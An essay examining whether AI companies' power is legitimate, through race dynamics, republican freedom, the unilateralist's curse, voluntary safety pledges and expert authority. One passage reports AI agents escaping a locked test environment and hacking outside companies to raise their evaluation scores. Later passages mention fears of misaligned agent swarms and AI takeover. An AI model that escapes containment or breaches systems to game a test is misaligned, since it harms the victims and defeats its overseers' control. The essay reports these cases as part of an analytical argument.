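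Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard description of this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither competed. A company in that position may reason correctly about its own choice and still help produce a result that every company regrets.

Any given company may still be right about its rivals, and one company may well be more careful than the rest. But outsiders hear the same claim from each company, so they need evidence that does not come only from the company making it.

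Suppose such evidence exists, and a developer's entry reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 14%. This would be a very good result. In Lazar's terms, it helps to meet the "what" standard, because the developer uses its power for a justified end. But it does not meet the "who" standard, because everyone still faces a 14% risk and can fairly ask who authorised one company to decide that this was the best available option. The engineer who evacuates a town before a flood faces the same question, although she can at least point out that she had no time to ask anyone.

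Karpf accepts much of Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom, and concludes that people who take it seriously should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries about whoever would take over that power. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He is in effect using the "someone worse" argument against regulators.

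### Whether anyone could slow down in 2026

The race argument also assumes that nobody can slow down. In 2026 several companies and a president put this to something of a test.

On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment. They had hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

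A week later, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools for slowing down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

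More than 1,200 people had signed the statement by the next day, according to Fortune (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. According to a count reproduced by thezvi, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. Hardly anyone from SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, seems to have signed. The statement is therefore better evidence of what many senior researchers think than of opinion across the industry. One of these researchers, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said that no individual actor was willing to stop alone, so they had to coordinate. On this view, the race argument holds when one company considers stopping alone, but not if all of them agree to stop together.

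Amodei's essay of September 12 went further and called for slowing the rate at which AI models improve, though not for halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among developers in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

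This is a notable but partial change from January. The January essay already allowed for a slight slowdown if export controls kept advanced chips from authoritarian states. In November, Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow AI development the same day (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that details still had to be settled, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Amodei worried that competition law might prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. According to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express, Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or new legislation.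 He promised to admit independent evaluators but did not commit to a particular pace of development. Until somebody sets a limit, a company gives up little by agreeing that everyone should slow down.

The pauses are better evidence because they delayed the companies' work. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group.

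Anthropic then postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work while smaller experiments continued. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei announced all this on November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, and said that no incident had caused the delay.

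So a leading company can slow down for some weeks, even while it is trying to please investors. It is less clear whether rivals would do the same. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, and thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI also released new ones that month. Both companies released these models before Amodei announced the delay, so the releases are little evidence of how rivals would respond to it.

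Trump rejected the slowdown within days of the September essay. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments also said halting AI was not an option. Trump could have asked Congress to set a speed limit, or at least to let companies agree on one. His refusal was a choice, which counts against the idea that the race is beyond human control. But its effect on a single developer is much the same as if nobody had a choice, because the developer has to expect its American rivals to continue.

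### China and possible defectors

In 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He suggested using export controls to build a lead and then spending part of it on safety, perhaps six months of a two-year lead. By November 2026 he put the American lead at rarely more than 6–12 months. A six-week delay uses up between a ninth and a quarter of that. The extra year or two that he hoped for in September would use up all of it. By his own figures, then, American companies can afford short pauses whatever China does, but a slowdown long enough to make the difference he wants requires either China's cooperation or a much larger lead. (thezvi thinks that the lead is already larger than Amodei says, and that the danger of China catching up is manageable.)

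Nobody knows whether China would cooperate. Hsiao reports that Chinese state media called the September proposal an American containment strategy. Amodei had combined the proposal with restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A hostile response to that offer does not show how China would respond to limits that applied equally to both countries. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which shows that the two governments can agree on something, but a hotline requires neither to give up any progress.

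Even if companies agreed to slow down, one of them could secretly carry on, and the more companies slowed down, the more it could gain by doing so. The pauses of 2026 do not show how serious this problem is, because each company announced its own pause and none was relying on a rival to keep a promise. Amodei now says that only a law can ensure that all companies comply. An American law could bind Google and xAI, but not a laboratory in China.

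## Whether good intentions make the power acceptable

Until a law binds every AI developer, the public depends partly on company leaders choosing to be careful. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their purpose is to benefit humanity, not only to make a profit, and their defenders often argue that power is safer with people who mean well. Suppose the leaders of both companies are entirely sincere.

Their sincerity would affect how much we should blame them. A developer that tests a model carefully, believes it is safe and turns out to be wrong deserves less blame than one that hid a bad test result. Sincerity would also affect whether we should trust them, because outsiders need an AI company's staff to speak up if they discover a danger that no law covers, as they may. And people who want to avoid harm are more likely to avoid it, so good intentions help to meet Lazar's "what" standard, which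 requires power to serve justified ends.

Good intentions do much less to satisfy the "who" standard. A neighbour who wants the best for your children doesn't get to choose their school. Bad intentions can deprive someone of authority, as when a judge takes bribes, but a lawyer does not become a judge by being honest.

A defender could grant that the people in charge lack a mandate but argue that this might not matter if they really are good, since those under their power may come to no harm.

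### The kindly master

The republican philosopher Philip Pettit argues that it is not a technicality, because people who depend on someone's goodwill are unfree even if he never harms them. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, starts from a point that Isaiah Berlin made about prisoners. If freedom meant being able to do what you want, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Berlin concluded that all the options in a choice must be open, like doors, including the ones a person has no wish to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who has left every door open but can shut any of them when he likes. His argument runs as follows:

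1. A person chooses freely only if every option is open, whichever one she prefers.
2. If someone else can close an option whenever he likes, she can take it only because he lets her.
3. She is therefore not free in that choice, even if he never closes anything.
4. A kindly master can close any of his slave's options whenever he likes.
5. His kindness makes him less likely to use this power, but he still has it.
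6. So the slave of a kindly master is unfree.

In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit traces the image to ancient Rome, where being unfree meant having a master, even a gentle one. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) also apply the argument to nineteenth-century marriage. The law gave husbands considerable discretion to use or threaten force against their wives. A kind man's wife was better off than a cruel man's, but she too could do as she wished only while her husband's goodwill lasted.

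Republican theorists do not object to all interference. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on his terms, so she does not dominate him. She would dominate him if she made him wait because she had decided for herself that he drank too much.

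A company that can rewrite its model's values or cut off a customer at its own discretion has something of the doorkeeper's power, and that power grows as people come to rely on the model. The company is still not a slave master, since most users can leave and nobody owns them. The argument fits the danger of catastrophe less neatly, because republicans usually have in mind someone who deliberately obstructs, threatens or deceives another person, whereas a developer might kill people by accident. Even so, whether those people remain in danger depends on what the developer decides.

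Immanuel Kant had a related objection to benevolent rule. In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, he described a "paternal government" that treats its subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them. They depend on the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy and to be kind enough to want their happiness. Kant called this the greatest despotism imaginable. He thought people may seek happiness in whatever way seems best to them, provided they leave others the same freedom.

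Kant's objection applies to only some AI decisions. When Anthropic withholds a model because criminals might use it to attack hospitals, it is protecting people from one another, which Kant thought a legitimate aim for a state. A developer whose chatbot withholds information from an adult for her own good is closer to his paternal ruler. So is a developer that decides for everyone that possible future cures are worth a risk of catastrophe.

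Kant and Pettit could disagree about what would outweigh the objection. Lovett and Pettit note that republicans usually value freedom from domination because it makes people's lives go better, while Kantian republicans such as Rainer Forst value it for other reasons. If it matters because of well-being, a large enough gain in well-being might justify some domination. For a Kantian, a developer who points to that gain has not answered the objection.

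### Whether it matters how likely interference is

The philosophers Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter reply that people's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere with them. Kramer imagines a giant who could subjugate a whole community but has no wish to, and lives alone. If the giant will almost certainly leave his neighbours alone, Kramer thinks they lose hardly any freedom. The kindly master's slave is usually worse off than these neighbours because he has to stay on good terms with his master. He may be able to speak his mind, but probably not without being punished. On this view, the likelihood of punishment is enough to explain why he is less free, without appealing to his master's mere ability to punish him.

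Lovett and Pettit answer that republicans care about probability too, but want interference to be improbable even if the powerful person turns hostile, however unlikely that hostility is.

An invented example shows how the two sides disagree. A master has a 1% chance of turning against his slave, and nothing would stop him. An employer has a 20% chance of turning against a worker, but the law would stop him 95% of the time. Both the slave and the worker therefore face a 1% chance of interference. If only that probability matters, they are equally free. Lovett and Pettit consider the worker much freer, because his protection does not depend on what the employer wants.

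The worker does seem better placed, though a follower of Kramer and Carter can partly explain why. Outsiders can inspect a law but can only guess at a master's character, so a risk they estimate at 1% might really be 10%. Likewise, someone who thinks that only probabilities matter still has a reason to prefer outside controls on an AI company to its chief executive's good character, because the controls limit the damage if he has been misjudged.

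Thomas Simpson objects that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines three kind masters, any two of whom could together coerce a slave, though none could do so alone. If one kind master dominates a slave, these three seem to do so jointly. But everyone lives among people who could likewise gang up on them. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of India's most oppressed castes, who takes water from a well in a village where people once lynched Dalits for doing so. His neighbours have since sincerely rejected caste, but only their convictions restrain them, and on Pettit's theory that is not enough to make him free.

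Simpson argues that turning to the state for protection does not help, because the state could also dominate people. Republicans therefore rely on the people's ability to resist the state, by revolution if necessary. But a population able to overthrow a government can also overpower any individual. Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on citizens' virtue, as older republicans believed.

Pettit argues that a power takes away people's freedom only if it is more or less ready for use, and that the mere possibility of people forming a powerful organisation doesn't count. Simpson replies that two masters can join forces in a moment. Lovett and Pettit accept that the people must control the state but reject Simpson's conclusion. They concede that total protection is impossible and seek enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, a standard they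 call the "eyeball test".

Domination also comes in degrees. In *Domination and Subordination*, a reply to another critic, Niko Kolodny, Pettit (2026) says that in modern republican thought any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom. So even if Simpson is right that no society can get rid of domination, a society can still have less of it. Simpson's objection also does little to justify an AI company's power, because a crowd of villagers would have to organise before it could attack anyone, while a developer already has the staff, the computers and a chain of command. But Simpson does show that no set of controls works unless some of the people who run it are decent.

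### When many well-meaning actors can each go ahead

Good intentions may not lead to good results if several people hold the same power, a possibility the argument has so far ignored. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help others develop defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Although they all want what is best for humanity, the most optimistic one has decided for everybody.

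This is the unilateralist's curse. Suppose an action is in fact harmful and each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. Each actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 0.1, the chance is 10% with one actor, 41% with five and 65% with ten, even though no actor becomes less careful or less kind as the group grows.

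In Bostrom and colleagues' fuller model, *p* depends on how bad the action is. Each actor estimates the action's value as the true value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is roughly even. A slightly harmful action is more likely to be taken than a terrible one, because more actors will mistake it for a good one.

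The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be a real example of someone who did harm with good intentions. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set the British bomb project in motion. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. But he acted out of concern for the public, and AI developers now reason in much the same way about their rivals.

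The curse fits the release of a model that anyone can download particularly well, because a single developer can release it and nobody can undo that. It fits the decision to build powerful AI less well, because the theory behind it applies to actions that are equally good or bad whoever takes them, and Anthropic claims that it matters a great deal who builds AI. That is a fair reply, although a developer's belief that it is the careful one could also be mistaken.

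### Shared errors and vetoes

The figures of 41% and 65% hold only if the actors make their mistakes independently. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge in an earlier version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that real actors are likely to share some information. AI developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and use similar safety tests. If they always reached the same judgement, adding more of them would make no difference. The table shows this case and an invented middle case in which they share a single judgement half the time and otherwise judge independently.

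| Number of actors | Independent errors | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |

Shared errors also make the remedies less effective, so they are not an improvement overall. If five actors with independent errors followed a majority vote, the chance of going ahead wrongly would fall from 41% to about 1%. In the middle case, it would fall only from 25% to about 5%. If the whole industry is too optimistic, perhaps because everyone in it stands to make money, *p* is higher than 0.1 for every company.

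Voting also raises the problem of who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the project was a bad idea and therefore never acquired the ability. A vote among frontier developers would have this bias. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that everyone the decision affects could vote, but do not settle the matter. Actors can also correct for the curse on their own by asking what they would believe if they knew they were the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, if there are two actors, each should go ahead only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that people who allow for their own fallibility in this way largely escape the problem.

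Giving more people the power to stop an action creates the opposite danger, that a good action will be blocked. If any one of five independent actors can veto a good proposal, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41%. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Similarly, if an agreement to slow down AI needed every leading company to sign, one mistaken company could prevent it.

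Acting alone is not always a mistake. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history may not support a rule against such acts. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have helped to balance another bias. It is at least doubtful that AI developers in 2026 are too deferential. Ellsberg's leak also let the public judge powerful people, while a developer that releases a dangerous model puts the public at risk.

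### Anthropic's promise to pause

Even a well-meaning company may change its mind. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safeguards to what its models could do. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to introduce stricter protections. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also committed to pausing if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

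Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected clear thresholds but found a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests could not show whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, and more powerful models had appeared by the time slower laboratory studies finished. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that it could afford the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 but might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that the strongest standard for protecting a model against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that competition had increased.

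The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises a public plan of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. This gives outsiders more information than before. But Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has largely given up hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

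Anthropic's reasons are serious, and it stated them openly instead of quietly defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet. Yet it says it already recognised in 2023 that a single company might find the later safeguards impossible, and it hoped governments would be helping by then. A promise to pause is most useful when a company cannot meet the required safeguards and its rivals are pressing ahead, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation approached.

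None of this proves that Anthropic's intentions got worse, but the episode shows how little a voluntary promise constrains the company that made it. Users and bystanders could not hold Anthropic to its pledge, so the company was still, in Pettit's terms, its own doorkeeper. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more versions by July.

### OpenAI's founders and its change of structure

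OpenAI's founders worried as early as 2017 about whether good intentions would last. They had started the organisation as a nonprofit, but OpenAI (2024) says its research progress early that year made them realise they would need billions of dollars for computing. By the summer, they and Elon Musk agreed to create a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk then demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

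In September, Elon Musk's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent him an email that his lawsuit against OpenAI later made public. They warned that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with better-than-human abilities, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they replied that his conduct in the negotiation suggested otherwise and that he might keep it "despite current intent to the contrary", according to the text in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

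Sutskever and Brockman's argument is close to Pettit's. They did not need to prove that Musk was lying, because a sincere intention could change once he had the power. Musk had said that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they thought a company on the way to AGI would matter more than any person who left it. Musk and his co-founders all said they worried that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AGI dictatorship.

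They also had doubts about Sam Altman. In the same email, they asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals, and said they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Altman later became chief executive.

Both sides have published these records to win an argument. OpenAI says Musk wanted either absolute control over it or a merger with Tesla, his car company, and that it refused because no individual should have such control. In his court filing, Musk claims that his co-founders secretly had other plans, and he quotes Brockman's private diary. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI answers that Musk never treated it as an independent nonprofit and borrowed its researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving software.

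In 2019, after Musk left, OpenAI set up a company that its nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control, saying that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. It dropped that proposal in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the cap but left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors.

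OpenAI has justified changes to its structure in much the same way since 2017, by saying that advanced AI is expensive. That reason is plausible, and if OpenAI's founders believed that humanity would be better off with them among the leaders, they could sincerely accept each change as necessary to stay there. But a company drifting towards profit would have taken the same steps and given the same reason. OpenAI's founding announcement said that it would be free of the need to make money for investors, and good intentions did not preserve that freedom. Two public officials with legal powers over the restructuring probably helped the nonprofit keep the control it still has.

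### When character is the only protection

The best way to defend good intentions is to accept most of these criticisms but argue that, although controls may be preferable, AI companies already have great power and the controls are weak or missing. On this view, until that changes, it matters a great deal whether the people in charge are honest and restrained. Simpson's conclusion about civic virtue supports this, and so does common sense, since someone who has to live under a master has good reason to hope for a kind one.

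People outside the company then need a way to tell who is kind. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements, because someone with worse motives would be less willing to make the sacrifice. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to merely want to look sincere. If sincere companies would turn down a lucrative contract, citing principle, 60% of the time, and the others 20% of the time, a refusal should raise her confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to 75%. A statement of values that both kinds would publish should not raise it at all.

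Anthropic's refusal to let the government use Claude without limits is fairly good evidence by this test, since it led to a federal ban. OpenAI's founders also faced consequences for refusing Musk, who withheld funding during the negotiations, leaving the investor Reid Hoffman to cover salaries. But neither refusal was purely a sacrifice. The founders kept the control they denied to Musk, and by Amodei's own account a reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit. A company that accepts one loss also may not accept a much larger one, as the withdrawn promise to pause suggests.

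Amodei himself does not ask people to rely on the character of AI executives. In his January 2026 essay, he listed AI companies among the main risks from AI, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports. He wrote that the companies could use their products to brainwash users and that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". He also warned that AI is very hard to restrain because it could earn trillions of dollars a year.

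A leader who believes this has a reason to give up some discretion while he still wants to. His judgement may change under pressure, or shareholders may replace him with someone who has different priorities. If he gives an outside body the power to stop a release, and cannot take that power back when the body uses it, he provides strong evidence of his good intentions and makes the public less dependent on them. A policy that the company can rewrite is much weaker evidence and leaves the public much more dependent on his intentions.

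## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

An outside body with the power to stop a release would usually know less about the model than the company that built it. The developer has the test results and employs many of the people who can interpret them. It can therefore defend its power by saying that it knows better, without mentioning its motives. Altman came close to this argument in September 2026 at Dreamforce, a business software conference. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’*, he said, "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing," and one reason he gave was that "we know the magnitude of this".

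Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, used the word guardianship for rule by people who claim to know best. Applied to AI, the case for it has four steps:

1. Decisions about advanced AI are technical, and many of them are urgent.
2. Experts make such decisions better than the public or its representatives would.
3. Bad decisions about AI could do enormous harm, so people have a strong claim to good ones.
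4. So experts should make the decisions.

Most people accept something like this when they board a plane and leave the flying to the pilot.

### Dahl's test case: nuclear weapons

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture given in Chile, Dahl (1985) traces guardianship to Plato and Confucius and finds it again in Lenin's theory of the vanguard party. Brutal governments have used the idea as an excuse, but Dahl does not reject it for that reason, since democratic ideas would also look bad if judged the same way. He tests the idea on nuclear weapons policy because few policies are as complicated and none could affect as many people.

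Besides the will to pursue the public good, guardians would need two kinds of knowledge. Instrumental knowledge is about how the world works, for example whether a missile can survive a surprise attack. Moral knowledge is about which ends are worth pursuing and how much to sacrifice for them. Dahl lists questions that instrumental knowledge alone cannot answer. May a country risk nuclear war to deter one? If an enemy has already destroyed its cities, should it destroy the enemy's? When would surrender be better than fighting on? An engineer who knows the yield of every warhead has no special insight into these questions, and Dahl suspects such work may dull people's moral sense.

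Dahl also doubts that the experts were as good at the instrumental part as they claimed. When the United States decided to put several separately targeted warheads on one missile, critics predicted from common sense that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the time of Dahl's lecture, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. In 1982 the centre responsible for warning of an attack on North America still had no reliable emergency power supply. The official in charge of the "Football", the briefcase with the president's launch codes, wrote that no president from Johnson to Carter could open it.

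These failures do not show that ordinary citizens would have done better. Elected presidents were in charge throughout, and democratic control of nuclear weapons has a poor record. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes a 1953 essay in which Dahl himself wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". More recently, van Buuren concluded in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that nuclear weapons are not sufficiently compatible with democracy under any view of what nuclear strategy requires. If the same is true of AI, voters could have every right to decide about it but no practical way to do so.

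### Technical judgements and acceptable risk

Dahl's best argument applies even to experts whose forecasts are always right. He asks his audience to choose between two strategies. One has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill nearly everyone in the United States. The other is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population.

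Suppose the first strategy carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone, and the second a 20% chance of one that would kill a quarter of the population. Expected deaths are 5% of the population under either strategy. People who care most about the country surviving will choose the second, and people who care most about avoiding any nuclear war will choose the first. The expert who supplied the figures has no further fact that would settle which to choose.

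Experts are no more consistent than other people in such choices. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that will kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200, while another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the first. But when the experimenters describe the same programmes by the number who will die, most choose the second, and sophisticated respondents change their minds as often as naive ones.

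A decision to release an AI model also has two parts. Biologists can judge better than voters whether the model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but not how much extra risk of an epidemic is worth accepting for a faster cure for cancer. In the autumn of 2026 Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, though not "really catastrophic risk", according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. Plenty of people would agree with him, but knowing how to train a neural network does not make him a better judge than other people of which risks are worth taking.

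In practice, reporting the facts is hard to separate from choosing what to do about them. When Anthropic's tests could not show whether a model was dangerous, someone had to decide whether an unclear result should count as a pass. That question is not a purely technical one, because the answer depends on whether a needless delay is worse than a dangerous release. So even if experts only reported the facts and others made the choice, someone outside the company would also have to decide how much proof of safety it needs.

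Even on the technical part, a public that wanted to defer to experts would have to choose which ones. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of it taking over would be roughly even (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. These estimates assume different policies, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but they give very different impressions of how safe it is to leave developers alone. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote in September that human experts cannot strongly guarantee how the most advanced systems will behave, or soon won't be able to, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026).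 Experts may still guess better than everyone else, but that is a weaker claim than the second step of the argument seems to be.

Urgency strengthens the case for letting experts decide in some situations. If a model escapes its sandbox, the engineers on duty should shut it down without consulting Congress. But a company prepares a training run or a release over months, which leaves time to consult others. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* recalls that the passengers on a plane hijacked on September 11, 2001, voted before they attacked the hijackers. A nation can't vote as quickly as a few dozen people in one cabin, but it can agree in advance on who may do what in an emergency, as it does with fire brigades.

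### Raz on following an authority for one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more careful version of the argument. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's, and answers that an authority has to perform a service for the people it directs. The core of this view is the normal justification thesis. As *The Service Conception* explains, it requires that a person would act better on the reasons she already has if she let the authority's directives guide her.

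Suppose a man has to take two medicines that may interact badly. He wants to get well, and the pharmacist knows more than he does about how to do so. By following her instructions, he serves his own purpose, not hers. To benefit from her knowledge, he has to let her judgement replace his own on the matter. If he overrules her whenever he disagrees, he will make the same choices he would have made alone.

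This is the strongest form of guardianship because superior knowledge justifies authority only when it helps the people under that authority. It also limits the expert's authority, since the pharmacist has no say in the man's choice of career.

Suppose a nurse will never use a developer's new model, but her hospital might have to close its wards if criminals used the model to attack it. The model could also lead to better treatments, so she has reasons both to want it and to fear it. The developer has tested it for months, and if she had to vote on its release, she would probably do better to adopt the developer's verdict than to guess. So the developer seems to meet Raz's test, at least for her.

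But doing better than the nurse's guess is a low standard that many others would also meet, so it does not single out the company that built the model. A regulator with the same test results and no shares in the company would probably serve the nurse's reasons better than the developer, which also has reasons of its own, such as revenue.

She also needs some way to know that the developer judges better. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani discusses Raz's condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. The man can check that his pharmacist has a licence, but the nurse has mainly the company's word about an unreleased model, unless outsiders can inspect the company's tests and past record.

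Raz adds an independence condition, which rules out authority over matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women do, but that would not entitle her to decide whom they marry. How much danger a society should accept for progress could be such a matter. *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority* stresses that the normal justification thesis is only part of his account. A developer that relied on the thesis alone would omit the independence condition, which is the hardest part for it to satisfy.

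Finally, releasing a model does not direct the nurse to do anything. Raz can explain why hospitals should follow a developer's instruction not to let the model set doses without supervision, but it is much less clear how he could explain why the nurse should put up with a danger the company has created. Raz's thesis also may not fit collective decisions well. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that it fails to capture the conditions under which even a democracy is legitimate.

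### Why being right does not make someone the boss

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, argues that knowing better what to do does not by itself give someone the right to rule. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at judging which to make, but he asks in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A grandmaster watching two beginners play chess can see better moves than they can, but she has no right to move their pieces.

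Estlund accepts that there can be legitimate bosses. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he said only that "because I know best" is not enough to justify rule by economists, the Pope or his own mother, even if they did know best (Cato Unbound (2006)). He argues that a claim to expertise can support political authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept it. If college graduates had extra votes, a reasonable citizen might suspect that they shared some bias that outweighed the benefits of their education. In his view, a reasonable suspicion is enough to defeat the graduates' claim, even if it is wrong (*Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Cato Unbound, 2006).

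A reasonable citizen might suspect that AI researchers are biased, even though they know more about AI than she does, because they chose to build this technology and many of them own shares in the companies that sell it.

Caplan found Estlund's standard close to circular, and thought "because I know best" a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also pointed out, in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), that majorities often do the bossing. If a panel of economists blocks a tariff, for example, it stops the majority from telling consumers what to buy. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, adds that Estlund's objection would defeat democracy too, presumably because reasonable people can also doubt majority rule. Estlund's best answer is that equal votes do not require anyone to accept that another citizen has better judgement. This creates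 a presumption in favour of equality, though someone who cares mostly about results may not see why there should be one.

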